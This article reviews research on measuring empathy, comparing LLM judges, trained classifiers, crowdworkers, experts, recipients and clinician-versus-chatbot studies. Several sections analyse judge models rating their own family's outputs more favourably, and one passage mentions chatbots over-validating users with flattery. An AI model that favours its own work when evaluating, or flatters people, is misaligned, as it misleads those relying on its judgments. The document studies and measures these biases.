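It is also unclear what caused the age pattern. All the children in the prompts had obesity and all the Alzheimer's patients were at least 70, so the effects of age and illness are hard to separate. Yao and colleagues say they designed the prompts to reflect real populations, not to establish causes. The judges read both the prompt and the speech, so GPT-4o may have been reacting to the patient's age and not only to the wording of the speech.

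The finding that affective empathy varied with the diagnosis was more robust. The differences were significant for both judges and both sets of speeches, although the order of the illnesses changed. Speeches about heart disease scored lowest in three of the four combinations, but those about obesity scored lowest when Claude rated GPT-4o's speeches.

#### Did either model favour itself?

Yao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o inflates its own affective empathy by 0.333 points and that Claude deflates its own by 0.256. Both figures compare one judge's scores for two different sets of speeches, so they include any difference in quality. Claude's supposed modesty means that Claude, too, rated GPT-4o's speeches higher. The interaction is:

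(2.679 − 2.346) − (2.340 − 2.083) = 0.333 − 0.257 = 0.076

Both judges rated GPT-4o's speeches higher for affective empathy. This shared preference therefore accounts for almost all of the apparent self-preference, leaving only about 0.08 points.

Yao and colleagues report only minimal bias for cognitive empathy, but each judge rated its own speeches higher, GPT-4o by 0.03 and Claude by 0.11, an interaction of about 0.14. The apparent self-preference is therefore larger for cognitive empathy, where the study reported less of it. Both interactions are small and were calculated from the published means, without a significance test.

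#### The comparison with four people

Four members of the research team rated 40 of GPT-4o's speeches on the same scales, ten for each of four groups of patients (African women, African men, European women and European men). All the patients had a high school education or less. All four raters rated the speeches to women, but only one rated each set of speeches to men.

GPT-4o gave significantly higher scores than the annotators in every group and for both kinds of empathy. Claude's scores did not differ significantly from the annotators'. Yao and colleagues interpret GPT-4o's higher scores as overconfidence about its own writing. However, GPT-4o was also more lenient than Claude on Claude's speeches, which the annotators did not rate, so its high scores could reflect general leniency. The results are also weak evidence that Claude's scores match people's, since a test on ten speeches can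 easily miss a real difference.

The human raters also differed from one another. Of two who rated the same 20 speeches, one averaged 2.35 for affective empathy and 2.65 for cognitive empathy, and the other averaged 2.75 and 2.25. Their 0.4-point gap on affective empathy is larger than the average gap between GPT-4o and Claude, and they disagreed about which kind of empathy the speeches expressed more strongly.

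The annotators found less affective empathy in speeches to African women than in speeches to European women (p = 0.029). Yao and colleagues say that the judge models failed to detect this difference. But both models' scores differed in the same direction (p = 0.138 for GPT-4o and p = 0.075 for Claude), and these differences might have been significant with more speeches.

### Three judges of mental health conversations

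In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared three newer judges: GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They wrote 20 scenarios in which a user talks to a chatbot about mental health, companionship or coaching and gradually puts it under more pressure, for example by hinting at a crisis. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each played the chatbot five times per scenario for ten turns, which produced 3,000 messages. All three judges rated every message on six qualities from 0 to 5. The composite score is a weighted average of these ratings, with 30 percent of the weight on crisis handling and 20 percent on empathy.

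The authors have a commercial interest in the result because they work for Keido Labs, which released its own judge model in the same paper and presents it as a better alternative. They paid for the study themselves and report no ties to the companies whose models they tested. Their human standard comes from only one psychologist, who also works for Keido Labs and helped design the rubric. The three judges can be compared with each other without relying on the psychologist, but claims about which judge is right depend on that standard.

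#### Agreement on each quality

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha for the three judges together and the average ICC for absolute agreement between pairs of judges.

| Quality | Alpha | Average ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Tone consistency | 0.81 | 0.28 |
| Crisis handling | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Advice safety | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| Boundary safety | 0.41 | 0.61 |
| Affective complexity | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Empathy | 0.24 | 0.30 |
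| Composite | 0.40 | 0.47 |

Empathy has the lowest alpha. In one case, a user vented anger and the chatbot added unprompted advice to call emergency services if the user might hurt anyone. Claude gave the message a 2 for empathy, and the other two judges gave it a 5. A constant difference in leniency cannot produce this gap on one message and close agreement on others.

Tone consistency seems the most reliable quality by alpha and the least reliable by ICC. Keeman and Keeman attribute this to a ceiling effect, because the judges gave nearly every message a 4 or 5 for tone. A ceiling explains the low ICC but not the high alpha. It would normally lower alpha too, as it did in the example of ten replies with nearly all top scores. Differences in the calculations may also have contributed, since the alpha treats the scores as ordered categories, while the ICC treats the steps between them as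 equal.

Either way, the 0.81 is poor evidence that the judges can recognise a consistent tone. When Keeman and Keeman compared the judges' average tone scores with the psychologist's, the ICC was only 0.06.

#### Leniency

Gemini was the most lenient judge, with an average composite score of 4.56, followed by GPT at 4.05 and Claude at 3.67. The difference matters most when an evaluator uses a fixed threshold to find dangerous replies. Gemini scored 9.7 percent of the relevant messages below the threshold for crisis handling, compared with 26.7 percent for GPT and 30.8 percent for Claude. An evaluator who replaced Claude with Gemini would find less than a third as many failures in the same conversations.

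Which judges were stricter depended on the quality they were rating. On boundary safety (whether a chatbot avoids encouraging dependence), GPT found more failures than Claude, 28.6 percent against 19.5 percent. But on the safety of advice, Claude found almost four times as many failures as GPT. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, how severely models rated hate speech also varied between questions.

The psychologist rated 173 of the messages that all three judges had fully scored. Gemini's empathy scores for these messages were on average 0.59 points higher than the psychologist's, GPT's were 0.28 higher, and Claude's were 0.25 lower. A stricter or more generous psychologist would have shifted all three figures by the same amount, so the gaps between the judges would have stayed the same, but a different judge might have seemed the most accurate.

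#### How much of Gemini's premium is leniency

Gemini gave the messages from Google's model an average composite score of 4.14, while the other two judges gave the same messages an average of 3.16. Keeman and Keeman report the difference, +0.99 from the unrounded scores, as Gemini's self-preference. They describe the equivalent figure for GPT and Claude, −0.12 in both cases, as mild self-criticism.

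These comparisons use the same messages, so they hold quality constant, but they do not remove leniency. Over all 3,000 messages, Gemini's average was 0.70 points above the average of the other two judges. The design produced 1,000 messages from each company's model. If all of them count equally in the published means, Gemini's lead on the other companies' messages can be worked out:

(3 × 0.70 − 0.99) / 2 ≈ 0.56

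Gemini therefore gave scores about 0.56 points higher than the other judges did, even when the writer came from another model family. This leaves 0.99 − 0.56, or roughly 0.4 points, as possible self-preference. The table shows the same calculation for each judge.

| Judge | Gap from the other two judges, own family's messages | Gap from the other two judges, other families' messages | Difference |
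|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.99 | +0.56 | +0.43 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | −0.12 | −0.04 | −0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.12 | −0.89 | +0.77 |

Claude had seemed slightly self-critical but now shows the largest sign of self-preference. It was much stricter than the other judges overall, but it rated messages from Anthropic's model almost as generously as they did.

The corrected figures for Gemini and Claude may still be too high. By the same arithmetic, Gemini gave the other companies' messages an average of about 4.77 out of 5. That left little room for higher scores, so its leniency could show more clearly on the lower-scoring messages from Google's model. The 5-point maximum could also have hidden some of Claude's strictness towards messages from Anthropic's model, if all three judges scored those highly. Claude also gave the messages from Google's model an average of only 2.68,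 so part of its 0.77 comes from harshness towards one competitor rather than generosity towards its own family.

### When one judge is both lenient and harsh

All of these corrections treat leniency as a fixed number of points. *EmplifAI* (She, Pereira and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, the most lenient judge in Keeman and Keeman's study, scored strong models higher than people did and weak models lower. Gemini and groups of three crowdworkers rated 100 Japanese conversations per model, in which the model played both a patient with a chronic illness and a supporter. The table gives average scores for general empathy on a five-point scale.

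| Model that wrote the conversations | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Crowdworkers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT o3-pro | 5.00 | 4.03 | +0.97 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen 32B | 4.25 | 4.04 | +0.21 |
| LLM-jp 13B, after extra training | 2.47 | 3.27 | −0.80 |
| Swallow 8B, after extra training | 2.30 | 3.16 | −0.86 |

Gemini's averages cover a range of 2.7 points, while the crowdworkers' cover less than 1. A correction would therefore have to compress Gemini's scores as well as shift them. Some of Gemini's harshness may come from a rule that automatically gave the lowest score to conversations in the wrong format, which would mostly affect weak models.

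Gemini and the crowdworkers ranked the models in nearly the same order, but Gemini scored GPT o3-pro clearly above DeepSeek, while the crowdworkers' scores showed no clear gap between the two. Within each model's set of conversations, the correlation between Gemini's scores and the crowdworkers' was 0.72 for DeepSeek, 0.61 for LLM-jp and 0.46 for Swallow. She and colleagues could not calculate a correlation for GPT o3-pro because Gemini gave all 100 of its conversations a 5. Gemini's scores therefore separated strong models from weak ones, but did not show which of GPT o3-pro's replies people found more empathetic.

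### Self-preference in rankings

Ranking prevents a judge from being lenient, because every judge must assign the same set of ranks. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) used rankings to measure self-preference in eight recent models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen. All eight answered 620 medical questions from practising physicians. Each then scored all the answers for qualities such as accuracy and completeness and ranked them from best to worst, without being told which model had written each answer.

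On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. All eight models showed some self-preference, from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is stronger evidence of self-preference than the studies of empathy provide, because the measure controls for both leniency and answer quality. But none of the scoring criteria was about empathy, so the size of the effect may be different for empathy ratings.

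Ansari and colleagues also calculated two other measures, and these sometimes gave opposite answers.

| Model | Own answer's rank compared with other judges' | Own answer's score compared with other judges' | Share of rival answers ranked below its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.22 places better | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.97 places better | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 0.73 places better | +0.64 | 30.2% |

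GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers lower than other judges did but ranked them more than two places higher, as a strict judge with a strong self-preference would. Comparing scores alone, as Keeman and Keeman did, would have made it look self-critical. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers above nearly all the others, but the panel as a whole also ranked them first, so their quality explains much of that result. Qwen 3.5 122B rarely ranked its own answers first but still placed them higher than the other judges did.

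Hiding the models' names from the judges did not prevent self-preference. When Ansari and colleagues repeated the test on 200 of the questions with the names showing, the average effect fell slightly, by 0.09 places. Removing the scoring criteria also made little difference. In simulated consultations with patients, which are closer to the conversations used in research on empathy, the effect was about half as large, between 0.53 and 0.62 places. The physicians' review of the answers was incomplete, so the study cannot show whether models ranked their own answers less accurately than the other judges did.

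#### Familiar text and difficult questions

Judges may favour their own family's answers because the text is familiar. Awuni and colleagues measured how well each judge could predict the words of each answer. On average, judges assigned about twice as much probability to the words in their own family's answers as to those in other families' answers. When the researchers controlled for this predictability, the estimated family preference fell by 61 percent. Predictable text might also be clearer or better, so this does not prove that familiarity causes the preference. A direct test would change how predictable an answer is while keeping its quality the same.

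Some researchers think most measured self-preference is not bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a model that answers a hard question badly may also be bad at judging answers to it. It might then choose its own wrong answer, but only as often as it would choose another model's. The paper therefore counts only how much more likely a judge is to favour its own inferior answer than a similarly inferior one from another model. According to *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Roytburg and colleagues attributed about 90 percent of measured self-preference to this kind of uncertainty about hard questions.

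This objection is hard to test for empathy. Researchers can collect mathematics answers that are definitely wrong, but people would have to judge which empathetic replies are inferior, and they often disagree. Confusion also seems less likely to explain the results of Ansari and colleagues and Awuni and colleagues, who compared several judges on the same answers. A judge that was merely confused would make errors in both directions, with no particular tendency to favor its own answers.

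### Trained empathy classifiers

Instead of asking a general-purpose model for a score, researchers can train a small model only to rate empathy. This classifier doesn't write replies, so it can't favour its own. But it does pick up the rating habits of the people whose ratings it was trained on, as Sharma and colleagues' model did.

In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a classifier on about 45,000 texts with empathy ratings, mostly from conversations and short essays. One version sorts texts into five levels of empathy. The other three predict a score directly, and two of these also learned from pairs of replies in which one was more empathetic. They then compared all four with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash as general-purpose judges, and with SocioT Warmth, an older automatic measure of warm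 language.

The test used pairs of replies to the same message. In the difficult pairs, GPT-4o wrote both an empathetic and an unempathetic reply, with similar length and content. In the easy pairs, the empathetic reply appeared beside a short neutral one. People rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the reply with the higher median rating counted as more empathetic. The table shows how often each rater picked that reply.

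| Rater | Difficult pairs | Easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Five-level classifier | 60.7% | 90.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.7% | 99.7% |
| Direct-score classifier | 58.3% | 97.0% |
| GPT-4o | 57.2% | 98.7% |
| SocioT Warmth | 50.7% | 11.7% |

Across the easy and difficult pairs together, Gemini agreed with people slightly more often than any of the trained classifiers did. The five-level classifier beat Gemini on the difficult pairs, but only by about three pairs out of roughly 300, a total inferred from the percentages. On the easy pairs, Gemini was nine percentage points ahead. These results give little support to Shi and colleagues' argument that a trained classifier is better at subtle distinctions because fluency, politeness and length can mislead general judges.

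None of the raters did well on the difficult pairs, but errors in the human ratings may be part of the reason. To prevent direct comparisons, Shi and colleagues had different people rate the two replies in each pair, and each reply got only three to five ratings. If the less empathetic reply happened to go to more lenient people, the order treated as correct could be wrong, and even a perfect judge of empathy would then disagree with it.

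SocioT Warmth almost always scored the short neutral reply higher in the easy pairs. Shi and colleagues had already noted that its scores for short texts may depend more on length than on empathetic wording. In a small test, it gave the longest and most sympathetic reply the lowest score and "Just OK" the highest.

The researchers also used the four classifiers and two general judges to check whether further training had made three small language models more empathetic. One method trained the models to be warm in every reply, and another trained them to adapt their tone to the topic. In 17 of 18 comparisons, the raters scored the uniformly warm version higher than both the original model and the adaptive version. They agreed less about the adaptive method. For a small DeepSeek model, adaptive training lowered the empathy scores from two classifiers but raised those from the other two classifiers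 and both general judges.

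## Experts, crowdworkers and recipients as human raters

Researchers usually check a judge model by comparing its scores with human ratings, so the result depends on which people they choose as raters. A message can follow the principles of good listening and still leave the recipient feeling misunderstood, so a judge model whose scores match experts' ratings may poorly predict how recipients feel.

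### Three groups rate the same conversations

In their 2025 comparison, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, Kumar and colleagues had experts and judge models rate 200 conversations that crowdworkers also rated. In each conversation, one person describes a problem and another offers support. Fifty conversations came from each of four datasets, and the raters used each dataset's own framework, or set of questions. The frameworks have 21 questions in total, which the researchers call sub-components.

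| Framework | Questions | Scale | Crowdworkers per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic Dialogues | 3 | 1–5 | 2 |
| EPITOME | 3 | 0–2 | 1 |
| Perceived Empathy | 9 | 1–7 | 2–4 |
| Lend an Ear | 6 | 1–5 | 2–11 |

Three experts and three judge models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) each answered every question about every conversation in the relevant dataset. The main results use Gemini's ratings. The table below shows agreement as weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of the gap between the ratings. The medians and ranges are over the 21 sub-components.

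| Comparison | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| One expert with another | 0.58 | 0.11–0.84 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median score | 0.60 | 0.17–0.86 |
| Crowdworkers with the experts' median score | 0.33 | 0.12–0.70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with crowdworkers | 0.30 | 0.00–0.63 |

The preprint gives the median for crowdworkers and experts as 0.33 in the results but 0.20 in the discussion. The sub-component values it lists have a median of 0.33, so the 0.20 seems to be a mistake.

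Gemini also tended to agree with the experts on the sub-components where the experts agreed with one another. The correlation between the two sets of kappas was 0.67, compared with 0.17 for the crowdworkers. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, told Kellogg Insight in *Can AI Help Humans with Empathy?* (2026) that judge models "are only as reliable as the framework is". If experts can't agree on what a question means, a judge model has no consistent standard to match.

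Crowdworkers agreed with the experts more than Gemini did on three sub-components: the relevance of a reply, its fluency, and the warmth or concern it expressed, as measured in EPITOME. Only the third measures empathy. On that question, the crowdworkers' agreement with the experts' median (0.70) was higher than the agreement between any two experts (0.35 to 0.56).

#### Why F1 scores mislead

Many studies of judge models treat the experts' median as the correct answer and report an F1 score, which combines how often a rater gives a score wrongly with how often the rater misses the correct score. Kumar and colleagues argue that F1 suits tasks with definite answers but is misleading for ratings on a scale.

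F1 normally gives no credit for a near miss. If the experts' median is 5 on a seven-point scale, a rating of 4 is counted as just as wrong as a rating of 1. Longer scales allow more near misses, so they produce lower F1 scores. The experts' average F1 was 63.9 out of 100 on EPITOME's three-point scale and only 32.0 on Perceived Empathy's seven-point scale, even though their agreement was better on Perceived Empathy when measured by average weighted kappa (0.60 against 0.46).

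Researchers sometimes split the rating scale in two, for example by counting 4 and above as empathetic, to reduce how often small differences between raters count as disagreement. The measured agreement then depends on the cut-off. When Kumar and colleagues compared one expert with the crowdworkers on how accepted a reply would make someone feel, F1 ranged from 45 to 94.7 across cut-offs. Nearly any two raters will agree if the cut-off puts almost every reply on the same side.

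### Is the judge as reliable as an expert?

Northwestern University's summary of the study said that chatbots are almost as good as experts at identifying empathy, and better than the average person. Gemini's median of 0.60 and the experts' median of 0.58 come from different comparisons, so the slightly higher figure doesn't necessarily put Gemini ahead. Experts were compared with one another, while Gemini was compared with the median of all three experts. That median is easier to agree with than a single expert's score because it is less noisy, as one unusual score barely affects it.

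A rough calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose a fourth expert, as reliable as the other three, had taken Gemini's place. Treat each expert's score as a part that all experts share plus independent noise, with a total variance of 1. A kappa of 0.58 between two experts then means that the shared part has a variance of 0.58 and the noise 0.42. If the noise follows a normal distribution, taking the median of three scores reduces it to about 0.19. For raters with the same average score, weighted kappa is twice the covariance (how far their scores vary together) divided by the sum of their variances. The fourth expert's expected kappa with the median is therefore:

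2 × 0.58 / (1 + 0.58 + 0.19) ≈ 0.66

Gemini's 0.60 is a little below this. Applying the same formula in reverse gives Gemini a kappa of about 0.53 with a single expert, compared with 0.58 between two experts. These figures are approximate because they come from applying one formula to medians over 21 questions. They still support calling Gemini "near-expert", but not saying that it has matched or overtaken the experts.

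The result also depends on the model. When the judges saw a few scored examples, their median kappas with the experts, calculated from the values in a supplementary table, were 0.53 for Gemini, 0.52 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.40 for GPT-4o. Gemini's figure is lower than the 0.60 in the main results, and Kumar and colleagues do not explain the difference. Asking the models to reason before scoring raised the median to 0.57 for Claude and 0.47 for GPT-4o but lowered it to 0.48 for Gemini.

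All three models were poor at recognising when a supporter dismissed someone's emotions. Gemini's kappa with the experts was 0.17 in the main results, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.51. This weakness matters to anyone who wants to use a judge model to find harmful replies, but it is not visible in a median over 21 questions.

The medians also give a lot of weight to one framework. Perceived Empathy supplies nine of the 21 questions, and the experts' answers to eight of those overlapped so much that Kumar and colleagues consider them redundant. A rater who agrees with the experts about whether a reply would make someone feel "understood" will probably also agree about "validated" and "affirmed", so the 21 results are far from independent.

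The comparison may also have favoured the judge models because their instructions contained the experts' guidance, while the crowdworkers received less or none of it. The experts, however, might have agreed more if they had practised together. They had only a brief overview of each framework, whereas communication researchers normally train raters until they reach a set level of agreement. Kumar and colleagues therefore call the experts' agreement a conservative lower bound. They cite earlier work in which trained raters using another measure of supportive communication reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73, compared with a median of 0.55 for their own experts.

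Judge models have also followed trained raters only loosely when scoring interpretations, another task with no answer key. Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, asked five models to explain in one sentence what a speaker meant in excerpts from interviews with mathematics teachers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores followed the same broad trends across the five models as the human ratings but differed substantially in size. Scores for individual excerpts diverged most when an interpretation was nuanced or not literal. Some of this gap may come from the rubrics, since Claude scored qualities such as correctness and faithfulness while the people scored accuracy, nuance and coherence.

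### Why crowdworkers give higher scores

Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 sub-components. The judge models' averages usually fell between the two. In the EPITOME conversations, crowdworkers saw a strong expression of understanding in 50 percent of replies, compared with 20 percent for the experts.

Kumar and colleagues call this "empathy inflation". They suggest that crowdworkers give a supporter credit for meaning well even if the words are clumsy, while experts judge what the supporter wrote. They also consider that crowdworkers may simply have made less effort.

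Leniency explains only part of the disagreement, because if raters differed only in leniency, one would not call a reply dismissive while another called it validating. In 48 percent of the Lend an Ear conversations where the experts' median score marked a reply as dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the same reply validated the person's emotions or showed understanding. No two experts disagreed in this way. The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because up to 11 crowdworkers rated a conversation, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with an unusual opinion.

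The design also made crowdworkers look less consistent than they might be. The same three experts rated every conversation, but different crowdworkers rated different conversations, so differences in the crowdworkers' leniency added to the noise. Kumar and colleagues argue that neither training crowdworkers nor averaging their ratings solves the problem. EPITOME's trained crowdworkers still fell short of the experts on straightforward questions, such as whether a reply explores the other person's feelings. Lend an Ear's average ratings, usually from three people, also agreed with the experts less than the experts agreed with one another. Neither dataset combined substantial training with several raters per reply, so the study doesn't show how well the two would work together.

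The type of rating task may also matter. In the 2026 study by Kumar and colleagues, lay participants reliably recognised replies that met the experts' criteria as more empathetic. Crowdworkers may therefore find it harder to decide whether a single reply deserves a 3 or a 5 than to pick the better of two replies.

### Recipients' own ratings

Calling scores "inflated" assumes that the experts' scores are right. This is reasonable for most of the frameworks, because their questions are about what a reply contains. But most of the Perceived Empathy questions ask raters to predict how understood, validated or accepted the recipient would feel, and the recipients answered six of the nine questions themselves.

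The crowdworkers predicted these answers better than the experts did, with a median weighted kappa with the recipients of 0.33, compared with 0.11 for the experts. The experts agreed fairly well with one another on the same six questions, with kappas from 0.39 to 0.69, so they shared a standard that corresponded only weakly to how recipients said they felt.

Kumar and colleagues suspect the crowdworkers' advantage is artificial. Most recipients gave scores of at least 5 out of 7, perhaps because it seems rude to say that a stranger's kind message did not help. If crowdworkers were generous for a similar reason, both groups would give high scores without noticing the same qualities in a reply.

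Weighted kappa can't rule this out, because it penalises differences in leniency as well as differences in ranking. Suppose the crowdworkers' and the experts' scores both correlate at 0.33 with the recipients' scores, and all three sets have a standard deviation of one point. If the crowdworkers have the same average as the recipients, their kappa is 0.33. If the experts' average is two points lower, their kappa is 2 × 0.33 / (1 + 1 + 2²), or 0.11. A difference in leniency alone could therefore produce the published gap.

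The other explanation is that crowdworkers resemble recipients more than experts do. Both groups are mostly ordinary people, who may not mind advice or a story about the supporter's own life, which experts mark down. Correlating each group's scores with the recipients' scores would help decide between the two explanations, because a correlation isn't affected by how lenient a group is overall. If the crowdworkers' scores also had the higher correlation, crowdworkers would be better than experts at telling which replies made people feel understood.

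Even 0.33 is low, so none of the outside raters were a good substitute for asking the recipient. Kumar and colleagues did not compare the judge models with the recipients, but on these six questions Gemini agreed moderately with the experts (0.45 to 0.63) and hardly at all with the crowdworkers (0.06 to 0.13). If Gemini learned the experts' standard, it may well also have been poor at predicting how recipients felt.

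Recipients' ratings also have limits, because a person can feel validated by a reply that flatters them or encourages a harmful belief. Groh warned about such over-validation in Northwestern University's article, giving the example of a chatbot telling someone they did everything right. An expert may have good reason to give such a reply a low score, so a developer who wants safe support can't rely on recipients alone.

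#### AttuneBench

The benchmark *AttuneBench* (2026) uses recipients' reports as its standard throughout. Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues recruited 11 adults in the United States, who held 200 conversations with chatbots on topics such as money, friends and politics. After each conversation, the participants went back through it turn by turn and recorded how their mood had changed, what the chatbot had done and what they would have wanted it to do.

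Participants also compared three replies at each turn: the chatbot's original, a new one it wrote after learning the participant's preferences, and one the participant wrote. The researchers then tested how well 11 other language models could predict these choices from the conversation.

The models often failed to predict which reply a particular person would prefer. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, choosing the preferred reply in 64.6 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Five of the 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, tended to rank the three replies in the wrong order. All the models were better at describing what the chatbot had done, and at least 83 percent of each model's yes-or-no answers matched the participant's.

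People from outside the conversations also struggled to predict the participants' choices. In a pilot with seven conversations, three annotators correctly predicted between 50 and 72 percent of them. The pilot is too small to show whether people or models are better at this, but it supports the finding from Perceived Empathy that an outsider often can't tell how a reply affected someone.

AttuneBench also shows the drawbacks of using recipients as raters. Each turn required so much work that participants often preferred shorter conversations, and with only 11 people, the results depend heavily on who took part. The models were worse at following the moods of the five participants who had mental health diagnoses. On a measure that gives partial credit for naming a similar emotion, the average was 0.202 for them and 0.310 for the others. Participants also wrote one of the three replies themselves,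 so some of their preferences may reflect pride in their own wording or familiarity with it.

### Writers' reports of their own feelings

Writers can also report how much empathy they felt, but this differs from the empathy that a reader can see in their text. In *Labels Generated by Large Language Models Help Measure People's Empathy in Vitro*, Hasan, Yao and colleagues (2025) used essays that people wrote after reading news stories about suffering. The writers rated their own feelings from 1 to 7 on six words, such as "sympathetic" and "tender". Hasan and colleagues call these self-ratings crowdsourced labels, though no other crowdworker rated the essays. They had Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 infer the same six ratings from the text.

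Llama and GPT-4 agreed well with each other (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.80) but poorly with the writers' own scores (0.27 for Llama and 0.19 for GPT-4). One writer wrote "my heart just breaks for the people that are affected" but reported an empathy score of 1.0, the lowest possible, while Llama gave the essay 6.4. Another writer summarized a mining disaster dryly and reported the maximum of 7.0, but Llama gave that essay 1.83.

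To find out which scores were more credible, Hasan and colleagues took the 20 essays with the largest disagreements. Three co-authors saw each essay with both scores, without knowing which came from a model, and chose the score that better reflected the empathy expressed. The majority preferred the model's score for 18 essays, and all three did for eight.

This is weak evidence that models rate empathy better than people do. The cases were extreme, so many probably involved writers who had answered carelessly, and they reveal little about ordinary disagreements. The assessors also had an interest in the result, although they did not know the source of the scores. Most importantly, the question favoured the models because the assessors judged the empathy in the text, as the models had, while the writers had reported their feelings. Someone can be deeply moved by a mining disaster and still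 write a dry summary. Kumar and colleagues (2026) describe a similar "silent empathy effect", in which people feel empathy but fail to express it.

In a second, more informative experiment, Hasan and colleagues trained a small language model to predict the writers' self-ratings and tested it on essays whose self-ratings they had left unchanged. In one set of training essays, they replaced a self-rating with Llama's score only if the two differed by more than four points. The correlation between the small model's predictions and the writers' self-ratings rose from 0.536 to 0.589. Some of the replaced self-ratings were therefore probably errors, since replacing them made other writers' self-ratings easier to predict. But when the researchers lowered the threshold to two points, the correlation fell to 0.455. The self-ratings that differed less from Llama's scores seem to contain information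 about the writers' feelings that Llama could not get from the text.

### Chatbots and clinicians

The choice of human rater also affects the widely reported finding that chatbots write more empathetic replies to patients than clinicians do. The finding became well known through a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, which used 195 questions that members of the public had asked doctors on a Reddit forum. The study compared the doctors' replies with replies from ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Three clinicians, who were not told who had written each reply, rated 45.1 percent of the chatbot's replies as empathetic, compared with 4.6 percent of the doctors'.

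Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed this study and 14 others from 2024. The chatbot received significantly higher empathy ratings than the human professionals in 13 of the 15. Combining the 13 studies with usable data gave an average advantage of 0.87 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.54 to 1.20), which the researchers describe as roughly two points on a ten-point scale. All of the combined studies used versions of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, which OpenAI has since replaced.

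None of these ratings came from the patients who had received the replies. In five of the studies, only healthcare professionals rated empathy. Six used both professionals and laypeople or "patient proxies", who stand in for the patient and sometimes have the same illness. One used only patient proxies, and the other three used students, trainees or researchers who coded the text. Fourteen studies measured empathy with unvalidated methods, often a single question with a five-point scale.

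Some of the studies, all from 2024, reported separate results for different groups of raters. In the table, a plus sign means that the group rated the chatbot higher, and a minus sign means that it rated the clinicians higher.

| Subject and chatbot | Professionals' ratings | Patients' or laypeople's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Thyroid conditions, ChatGPT-4 | + (p = 0.007) | + (p < 0.001) |
| Dermatology, ChatGPT-3.5 | − (p = 0.001) | − (p = 0.09) |
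| Lupus, in Chinese, ChatGPT-4 | +0.48 out of 10 (p < 0.001) | +0.18 out of 10 (p = 0.249) |
| Lupus, in English, ChatGPT-4 | +0.13 out of 10 (p = 0.80) | +1.32 out of 10 (p < 0.001) |

The lupus study gives the clearest sign that the choice of rater matters. Patients saw a large advantage for the chatbot in the English replies, where rheumatologists saw almost none, but rheumatologists saw the larger advantage in the Chinese replies. Patients are therefore not consistently more impressed by chatbots than doctors are. The thyroid and dermatology results are harder to interpret, because a smaller p-value can come from more ratings as well as from a larger difference.

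The one study to use a validated questionnaire found a much smaller advantage for the chatbot than the combined figure suggests. People standing in for patients with multiple sclerosis rated replies by ChatGPT-3.5 and by neurologists on the CARE scale, which has ten questions about a consultation and runs from 10 to 50. The chatbot scored 1.38 points higher. It is unclear whether the questionnaire, the raters or the neurologists' replies explain the smaller advantage.

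How empathy is measured can reverse the result. In one of the two studies that favoured clinicians, researchers counted expressions of appreciation, acknowledgement and compassion rather than asking for an overall rating. They compared conversations with dermatologists and with Med-PaLM 2, a medical model from Google. The dermatologists used more of these expressions in total, but the model used more expressions of compassion.

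Chatbots may score higher for empathy partly because their replies are longer and doctors write in a hurry. In a study of replies to plastic surgery patients, medical students rated ChatGPT's full replies as more empathetic than the clinicians', but the difference was not significant when ChatGPT's replies were brief. The doctors in Ayers and colleagues' study were answering strangers on Reddit for free, so their replies are a poor test of how doctors treat their own patients.

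*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) re-examines 65 of the questions from Ayers and colleagues' study. Trained assistants, who did not know that a chatbot had written any of the replies, rated the wording from 1 to 3. The doctors' replies averaged 2.42 for seeming hurried, compared with 1.11 for the chatbot's. The chatbot's replies also contained more validation, reassurance and collaborative language. The raters who preferred the chatbot were therefore responding to real differences in the text, but a doctor with more time might have written a different reply.

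### What raters believe about the author

Most studies that compare chatbots with clinicians do not tell raters who wrote each reply. Outside a study, patients may know or suspect that a chatbot wrote the reply, and this can change how empathetic it seems.

Ruben and colleagues tested the effect on 1,454 people recruited online. Each person read one patient's question and one reply, and rated the reply as if they were that patient. The researchers varied who wrote the reply and, separately, who they said wrote it. The table gives average empathy ratings on a scale from 1 to 5.

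| Real author | Raters believed a chatbot wrote it | Raters believed a doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctor | 2.33 | 2.58 |

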